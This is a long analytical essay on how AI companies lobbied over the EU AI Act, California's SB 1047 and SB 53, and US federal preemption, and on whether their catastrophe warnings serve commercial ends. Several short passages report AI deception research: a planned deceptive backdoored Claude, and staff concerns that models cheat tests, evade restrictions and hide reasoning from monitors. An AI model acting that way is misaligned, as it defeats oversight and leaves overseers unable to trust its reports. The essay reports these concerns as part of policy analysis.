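The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, sorts AI systems by risk. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators argued over whether a general-purpose model should count as high-risk because someone might use it for a high-risk purpose.

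In spring 2023, Sam Altman toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) contrasted these speeches with documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission. OpenAI had repeatedly told officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk, a label that would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*, some of OpenAI's proposed amendments appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

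This was probably hypocrisy in part, but the two positions are compatible. Altman's licence would have applied to models above a threshold of capability, while the high-risk rules would have applied to OpenAI's existing products and dealt mainly with present harms. A company can consistently want strict rules for future systems and light rules for the product it sells now. Critics of the warnings describe this pattern, but OpenAI made its requests in 2022, before Altman's tour and the statement on extinction, so it can't have relied on either to get what it asked for.

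Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) gives a fuller record. The Brussels group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to the Swedish government during the final negotiations.

| Proposed rule | What the companies wanted |
|---|---|
| Independent experts help to assess foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT | Microsoft: remove the references to independent experts |
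| Developers summarise the copyrighted works they train on | Google and Microsoft: remove the rule. Meta: deal with copyright in another law |
| Companies tell people when they are dealing with AI | Microsoft: only for images, audio and video. Google: only for deepfakes |
| Developers report environmental effects | Microsoft: report energy efficiency instead. Google and Meta also objected |

Meta also sent governments a 134-page document with new wording for dozens of articles and a justification for each change. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes no request that mentions extinction or loss of control. The group still concludes that the focus on existential risk was "useful to Big Tech firms", because it gave them access to politicians and distracted from current harms. It quotes no document to support this. Its closest evidence comes from Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European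 Parliament, who recalled that OpenAI's lobbyists demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her they were doing all they could to make AI safe, and then asked for "flexibility".

The companies' reaction to rules for the most powerful models is a better test. In October 2023, negotiators considered a special tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular checks by independent auditors. If companies warned of catastrophe to get rules that only the largest companies could meet, they should have welcomed this tier. Google asked negotiators to reject it, comparing it to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. Microsoft wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, which would have exempted its weaker ones. Microsoft's paper was dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, so someone had presumably told the company about it.

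Uber made the only request in these papers that is directly about work. It objected that the law would treat all AI used in employment as high-risk instead of judging each case. Late that month, negotiators agreed in principle to let companies assess for themselves whether a system in a high-risk category posed a significant risk, over the objections of the Parliament's own lawyers. That weakened a protection for people hired or managed using software. The argument for the change was that the rules were too broad, and it did not depend on warnings of a distant catastrophe.

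The outcome partly supports both sides. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the December 2023 deal on the EU AI Act dropped most of the binding duties that Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models, including checks on fundamental rights, but kept some transparency rules. Heavier duties applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and GPT-4 was the only such model at the time. Critics can fairly say that the rules about rights disappeared while the rules about powerful models survived. But OpenAI was then the only company with the extra burden, which would be odd if the rules were meant to shut out its competitors.

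France, Germany and Italy had pressed for the cuts to protect their competitiveness. The French and German governments hoped that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha could rival the American companies. Cédric O wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped to organise a letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate costs. The worry about barriers to entry therefore affected the law by giving smaller companies an argument for weakening it, and their large American rivals benefited.

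Companies also had far more access to officials than campaigners did. In the 2023 records that Corporate Europe Observatory analysed, 185 of the 277 meetings on AI registered by members of the European Parliament were with industry and its trade associations, as were 84 of the 97 held by senior Commission officials. Of the other Commission meetings, 12 were with civil society groups and one was with researchers. The US Senate hearings had a similar make-up. Charities that worry about extinction were presumably competing with trade unions for the same few meetings.

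The argument moved on to a code of practice on how developers can comply with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory attacked the drafting process in *Coded for Privileged Access*. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that others praised it as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical for many groups to follow.

### What released documents leave out

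Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024), in *Platform lobbying*, used similar documents to study an earlier EU law, the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle their users' posts. They warn that officials can black out the most sensitive passages, that much lobbying happens in meetings the public sees little of, and that watchdog groups tend to write about cases where companies seem to have got their way. They think it might be impossible, even with complete records, to prove that a particular meeting changed a law, because so many governments, parties and companies were trying to influence it at once. The consultation on the Digital Services Act alone drew 2,863 responses.

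Requests for documents on AI have often met resistance. *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation* (Vidal, 2025) describes how more than a year of requests to seven European governments for records of their contacts with large technology companies produced "minimal disclosures". The European Commission refused to release parts of four documents on the AI Act until a complaint to the European Ombudsman led to a settlement in November 2024. So although the published papers don't mention extinction, this is only modest evidence against the claim that catastrophe warnings serve the industry, since companies could have raised the subject in conversation.

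Gorwa and colleagues also describe a leaked Google plan for influencing the Digital Services Act, which a French magazine published in 2020. The plan included ideas for pressuring a particular commissioner and setting departments of the European Commission against each other. A similar plan in which an AI company proposed using fear of extinction to win a licence or delay a law would be strong evidence of intent. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor TIME reported finding one.

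### OpenAI's early emails

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The lawsuit revealed emails that the founders wrote years before they had a product to advertise.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He added that their project would "aggressively support all regulation". Earlier that year he had published the remark about the greatest threat to humanity that Blumenthal later quoted to him. His private view was therefore much the same as his public one, which is hard to explain if the fear was only a sales pitch. But OpenAI's requests to the EU seven years later contradicted his promise to support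 all regulation.

The emails also show that a real fear can serve a company's commercial interests. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, worried that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but said that sharing its work was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Secrecy could protect the world from a reckless rival, and it would also protect OpenAI's business from competitors. By September 2017, while negotiating over who would run the company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, were telling Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over the technology, and that they feared what one person might do with it.

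Like documents released by a watchdog, these emails are a selection, because each side in a lawsuit publishes the ones that help its case. They are also about OpenAI's founders, so they aren't evidence of what executives at Google or Microsoft believed.

Anthropic's founders feared advanced AI, but the company held that safety research required building some of the most advanced models, so its fears and its business plan both gave it reason to build them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 staff meeting at which Evan Hubinger planned a deceptive version of Claude. It would appear to be a helpful assistant while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and the team would then test whether standard training removed the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume that the deception would survive training.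 People who only wanted a frightening story would have had no reason to give that warning, though the presence of a journalist may have affected what they said.

### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest unreleased models were safe to release. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their two main concerns were that training by rewards can teach a model to cheat on its tests and get round its restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI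 Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes one researcher as saying that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

These insiders sounded at least as worried in private as their employers do in public, which would be surprising if the warnings were only marketing. Anonymous sources gain no fame, and a publicist would be unlikely to arrange for employees to say that their leaders might put profit before safety, as some of these did. The report is therefore good evidence that many people who build AI sincerely fear it. It is weaker evidence about the executives, whose motives the employees doubted. It also doesn't show what share of staff agree, because frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

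The same story could still have worked as advertising. Axios also reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The story does not seem to have impressed investors, since Anthropic's shares fell below the price of their first sale in early trading that day. But share prices move for many reasons, and some of that trading may have come before the article.

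The companies' replies are harder to interpret. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", but also that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The latter is a reasonable point about danger, and also an argument against shelving a finished product. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. The delay presumably cost money, which makes it better evidence than a statement, although stronger security also protects a valuable model from theft.

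### How sincere warnings can still pay

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to do it too. Suppose one company's leaders believe that powerful models need outside testing and already spend $30 million a year on it, while a rival spends $5 million. A law requiring $30 million of testing would add nothing to the first company's costs and $25 million a year to the rival's. The first company would gain the same advantage even if its leaders didn't believe their own warnings. The public may also benefit if the tests work.

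Sincere warnings can also hurt the companies. After the Axios report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year, and Representative Greg Casar wanted Congress to hear from the employees directly. Neither mentioned jobs in the reactions IBTimes UK reported. That is unsurprising in response to a story about safety, but it shows that sincere warnings can compete with jobs for lawmakers' time as easily as cynical ones can.

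Companies can also benefit from other people's sincere beliefs. One of Wei's interviewees said that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs", without paying anyone to change their mind. A company that wants licensing can fund a researcher who fears extinction, while one that wants no rules can fund a researcher who thinks the fear is absurd. Both researchers would be saying what they believe, but the funding would help determine which of them the public hears.

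## Which safety laws the companies supported and opposed

If company heads warn of catastrophe to win laws that protect them from competitors, their companies should support such laws when legislators propose them. American legislators have drafted several AI safety bills since 2024, and the companies' letters about some of them are public. A letter doesn't prove a motive, because a company can endorse a bill it expects to fail, but in a letter the company takes a position on particular clauses, which it doesn't do in a speech about extinction.

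### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol for preventing catastrophic harm and hire an outside auditor. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, they would also have needed a way to shut a model down and would have had to take "reasonable care" that it did not cause a catastrophe. Under the early August version, a first violation could cost a developer 10 per cent of what it had spent on computing power for the model, and a later one 30 per cent.

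In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Altman had suggested licences to the US Senate in 2023, so in that respect the bill required less than he had proposed.

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In OpenAI's letter to Wiener (2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the bill's aim but argued that biological and nuclear dangers are national security matters that federal agencies are better equipped to handle. He thought that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*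 (2024). That reply is only partly fair, since someone who thinks a state shouldn't be making a rule doesn't need to dispute its clauses. The bigger weakness in Kwon's case is that he had no binding federal law to offer instead. The frontier-safety bill he said OpenAI had endorsed would have given Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which had no power to block a model.

Kwon also suggested that states could usefully regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring. OpenAI was pointing to present harms while legislators were considering catastrophe, the reverse of what the distraction claim would lead us to expect.

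Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet neither of their companies supported the first major American bill aimed at that kind of danger.

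Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they adopted many of the changes it proposed. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He liked the requirement that companies be honest with the public about their safety plans, and he thought that tying a company's liability to the quality of its plan would encourage better plans. He also approved of the bill's threshold because it would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" while "largely exempting smaller players". A company that wanted a barrier to entry would have had no reason to praise that exemption.

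The amendments weakened the bill, though. Legislators dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm had occurred. Amodei still objected to short deadlines for reporting incidents, to rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and to whistleblower protections that he considered open to abuse. Anthropic moved towards support as the bill became easier to comply with, which fits the idea that companies want weak rules.

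Yew and Judge quote this letter's warning against legislating too early. In the next sentence, Amodei argued that the science's immaturity is also a reason to push companies to invest in it. He ended by supporting a flexible law, so the letter is poor evidence that Anthropic used scientific doubt to avoid legislation altogether.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts the companies' "pro-regulation" message of 2023 with their resistance a year later. It also thinks fear of extinction often drew attention away from the harms of corporate AI. The record on SB 1047 supports the institute's charge of inconsistency, at least against OpenAI. It is only moderate evidence against the idea that large developers wanted regulation to protect them from competitors, because even a purely selfish lab would oppose a law that exempts small firms.

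### Lighter laws in California and New York

After the veto, state legislators turned from liability to transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill would all require major developers to publish safety and security protocols. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

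| Law or proposal | Main provisions | Size threshold | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Safety plan, outside audits, shutdown ability, liability | Over $100 million to train the model | OpenAI and a16z opposed; Google and Meta raised concerns; Anthropic gave hedged support after amendments |
| SB 53 (California, in force January 2026) | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Anthropic endorsed; OpenAI wanted other agreements to count as compliance |
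| RAISE Act (New York, in force from January 2027) | Published safety framework, incident reports | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, as amended | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support but wanted a federal law |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (Congress, defeated 2025) | No state regulation of AI for ten years | None | US Chamber of Commerce supported; Anthropic opposed |

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had done both, so it would already have complied with the state law under this proposal. It also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, arguing that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". That request is evidence against the view that OpenAI wanted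 the law to shut out start-ups.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law required little that Anthropic did not already do, since the company had published its own safety policy in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic now keeps both a compliance framework for SB 53 and its own policy, and suspects that only its own policy guides what it does. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a tenth of the smallest first fine in the example from SB 1047.

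SB 53's definition of a frontier model also leaves gaps, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than that. If he was counting all the training, most of those models fall outside the definition in a law that Anthropic endorsed. Anthropic may not have foreseen this in 2025, when developers still expected each generation of models to need far more computing power.

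This record supports the claim that companies prefer weak rules to strong ones. It doesn't show that their warnings produced the weak rules, because OpenAI, Google and Meta worked to defeat SB 1047 with arguments about innovation and federal authority. If anything, warnings from Hinton and Bengio added support for the stricter bill. Some states have since gone further. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

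### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described being frightened by the systems the company builds. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

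Amodei answered in a public statement a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported the California law because Congress had not passed one. The following September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that such advocacy gets the company accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

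The exemption is a good answer to the charge as Sacks made it. A start-up can't suffer much from duties that don't apply to it, and Anthropic's lukewarm support for SB 1047 makes it an unlikely leader of a national campaign for state regulation. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic shares interests with start-ups that build products on Claude but competes with those that train their own models.

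Sacks could have made a better case that SB 53 favored Anthropic over its large rivals. Amodei had complained in his 2024 letter that some companies had no safety plan and others were vague about theirs. SB 53 may therefore have given Anthropic the advantage that the former congressional staffer described to Wei, in which a law requires what a company already does. But competitors with revenue above $500 million can easily afford to publish a plan, and Sacks did not try to show that the law moved policy away from the public interest.

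### "Regulatory capture" as an argument against rules

Defenders of regulation counter that "regulatory capture" has become a slogan for blocking rules of any kind. Someone who wants no regulation can appear to defend small firms and consumers by saying that a bill will entrench the largest companies.

In a letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) warned that big software companies have "armies of lawyers" and that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". The firm had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so it stood to lose from the bill whether or not the bill helped big tech.

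Some of its objections were reasonable. Several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million, so the threshold might not have exempted them. The bill also applied to modified copies of covered models. And because the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, a model trained with a quarter of a fixed computing threshold would have a successor that reached the threshold in about a year.

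a16z did not say that it would accept the bill with a better threshold, and a higher threshold would not have answered its other objections. It argued that the bill was unconstitutional, that existing law already prohibits building weapons of mass destruction, and that regulators should not intervene before developers release a product. Google, Meta and OpenAI also didn't want the benefit that a16z thought they would receive, which weakens its claim about big tech.

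Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the AI safety community, argues that quarrels between people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe help companies that want no rules at all. The article counts thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta and reports about ten at IBM. It suggests that Meta's Nick Clegg had a reason to encourage the quarrel when he called for attention to current problems. Like Sacks's charge against Anthropic, this is a guess about motives.

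The counter-charge can also be used to avoid arguing about whether a rule favours incumbents. An investor who profits from blocking the rule may still be right that it does. Critics who want much stricter regulation worry about capture too. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) fear that companies will write weak rules for themselves. They want the worst uses of AI banned outright and AI tested before release.

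### One federal law or fifty state laws

OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047 was that the federal government should make the rules. A company that believes this should support a strong federal law and hesitate to back the removal of state laws before one exists.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to remove state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and a Senate committee rewrote it so that states would have to comply to get federal broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium on behalf of hundreds of businesses. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times and proposed a federal transparency law. The Senate voted down the moratorium in July. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters feared a tangle of state rules, while opponents thought AI was moving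 too fast for Congress to regulate alone.

Brennan and colleagues were glad that Amodei opposed the moratorium but distrusted his alternative. They feared a federal law that would require a few disclosures and stop states from doing more. They pointed to what happened with facial recognition. In 2019, when campaigners were calling for bans, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to supporting it. Washington state then passed a law that Microsoft supported, with optional audits instead of the ban on police use that many campaigners wanted.

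Their prediction has been wrong about Anthropic so far. Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay, quoted by thezvi, that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for exceptions, but a company seeking protection from state law would not have asked for these terms.

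The prediction fits other parts of the industry better. The venture capital firm a16z argued in *Preemption explained* that conflicting state laws hurt start-ups most, because they have less money and fewer lawyers than their competitors. That is plausible for laws that cover every business using AI, but it is a weak reason to override SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall only on companies with large revenues. Yet according to Just Security, state AI safety laws like these were the White House's chief target for preemption.

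The proposals have changed a good deal since the moratorium failed. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in November 2025. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in return, including a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish safety frameworks.

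FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the California and New York laws. The draft counted a risk as catastrophic even if the deaths or damage came from several incidents, and it required companies to report critical incidents even if no actual harm had occurred. But it left out one kind of incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. It also covered only developers with revenue above $50 million.

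In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the proposal the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption of state laws. ArcaMax reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the proposal's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption because states had done more for child safety and consumers. So a group concerned about catastrophe also defended laws against present harms.

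Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Over eighteen months, the leading proposals went from a ten-year ban on state rules to a federal minimum. During the same period, warnings of catastrophe became more frequent and AI systems much more capable. If the warnings affected this part of the debate, they probably made it harder to give the industry the exemption it wanted.

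### Binding rules and company standards in late 2026

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and give the government power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Distinctive provision |
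|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a formal Republican backer, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime, the closest of the three to what Altman suggested in 2023. OpenAI's response to it will be better evidence of whether the company supports that idea than anything it has said about state laws.

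The companies had already accepted a much weaker arrangement. In September Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on AI regulation. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Some of the signers had warned of extinction and others had not, so the accord is good evidence that a voluntary pledge suits nearly everyone in the industry, whatever they say about the danger.

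On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published competing plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of development. Public agencies or organisations they license would test models, and could block the training or release of any model that lacked adequate safeguards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, he also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

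In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that each developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. They described how far AI should go as a question "that society must answer", but their plan gives governments no specific role. Diario TI notes that the plan also leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

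This supports the suspicion that companies prefer rules they write themselves, but it applies much more to OpenAI's plan than to Anthropic's. OpenAI's September pause gives it a practical reason to want common standards, but a binding law would serve that purpose better than an unenforced agreement, because a company that ignored the agreement would gain the lead that the others had given up.

OpenAI suggested measuring the limits partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Pretraining loss expresses the same quantity, and a lower loss means better prediction. Four days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but described several drawbacks of this one. The main drawback is that developers can greatly improve a model without changing its loss through reinforcement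 learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. IT之家 reports that he compared four OpenAI models using an index that combines scores from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek rewards in unintended ways. He prefers combining ability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside companies, and a delay before companies use new models internally.

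Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection is strong because the figures concern OpenAI's own products. It also shows a danger of letting companies design the rules. Even without intending to cheat, a developer may choose a measure that leaves its most successful method unrestricted, and a legislator would struggle to notice.

Amodei's proposals could benefit Anthropic too, because outside evaluators already work inside the company. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he published them and announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Whatever caused the rise, investors did not treat the delay and the call for regulation as a disaster. A sharp fall would have made it harder for the chief executive of a newly listed company to repeat the message.

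### The warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property.

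The complaint cites acknowledgements by the companies' leaders that AI could someday destroy humanity, as well as cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* names Amodei and Musk among the leaders quoted. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction".

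No court has ruled on the suit, and an order halting a whole industry would be extraordinary. But the legal risk that Casper and colleagues described is now real, and executives who wanted only publicity would have been wiser not to give a probability. A warning can also harm companies whose leaders did not give it. Meta is a defendant even though its leaders did not sign the 2023 statement.

In other cases, states suing OpenAI over present harms have also asked for limits on future models because they fear losing control of AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that policies should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves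 or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

The nonprofits' complaint includes one direct claim of distraction, that the threat from advanced AI forced the groups to divert resources from other planned work. They had a legal reason to say this, because California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. They blame the companies' models for the diversion, not the companies' warnings.

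## Who funds the advocates, the research and the campaigns

A company's spending to influence a bill gives a better idea of how much it cares about the bill than its public letters do. US law requires companies to disclose their federal lobbying every quarter. It also requires super PACs, the political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, to name their donors. Charitable grants and company funding for research are harder to trace. A payment shows that the funder wanted something, but it rarely proves that the funder got it or that the money changed what the recipient said.

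### Lobbying in Washington

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One, found that six technology companies employed 324 lobbyists between April and June 2026, about six for every ten members of Congress.

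Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, spent nearly $6 million in those three months. That was three times as much as Anthropic, whose chief executive did sign. But the totals cover all of a company's lobbying, and Meta also faces laws on children's safety and competition, so much of its spending may have had nothing to do with AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI started lobbying later, and their spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Between July and September it spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, the highest quarterly total each had reported, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Adding the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp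 Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings the nine-month totals to about $5.6 million for Anthropic and about $3.8 million for OpenAI.

Anthropic's third-quarter filing listed child safety online, export controls, the electricity costs of data centres and an executive order that renames AI "superintelligence". OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Neither report mentions help for people who lose work to AI. Most of the subjects aren't catastrophic risks either, so the filings look more like lists of business concerns than an attempt to distract lawmakers with talk of extinction.

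Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a lobbying filing names a subject but not the company's position on it. A company that lists AI safety standards may want strict ones or none. The amount spent also doesn't show whether officials did what the lobbyists asked. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted by PYMNTS, thinks the spending has been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

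Safety groups lobby too, with much less money. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* reports that the group linked to the Center for AI Safety spent about $420,000 on lobbying in 2025, though the site's automated check could not confirm the figure. If the figure is right, Anthropic spent nearly five times as much on lobbying in one quarter of 2026 as that group did in all of 2025.

Some people in the AI safety movement would also count the companies' policy teams as lobbyists. These teams hire from the charities and think tanks that work on catastrophic risk, so campaigners and officials often treat their proposals as expert advice. The critics argue that training the best models costs so much that only investors and cloud providers who expect a large return will pay for it, and that these funders would move their money to a rival if a company gave up much profit for safety.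 In their view, the company therefore can't let its policy staff publish anything that would seriously hurt it, and the staff may censor themselves without being told to. The critics conclude that people who fear catastrophe would do more good in government than at the companies, except in technical safety research, because companies also want their products to work safely.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone being insincere, so the sincerity of a company's staff doesn't rebut it. Anthropic's recent call for public authorities to be able to block its models is a better answer, because it would be hard to explain if the company's policy staff could propose only measures that don't hurt its business. But a proposal puts little burden on the company until it becomes law. If Anthropic still supports such a bill when it would delay one of the company's releases, the critics will have been wrong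 about at least one company.

### Two networks in the midterms

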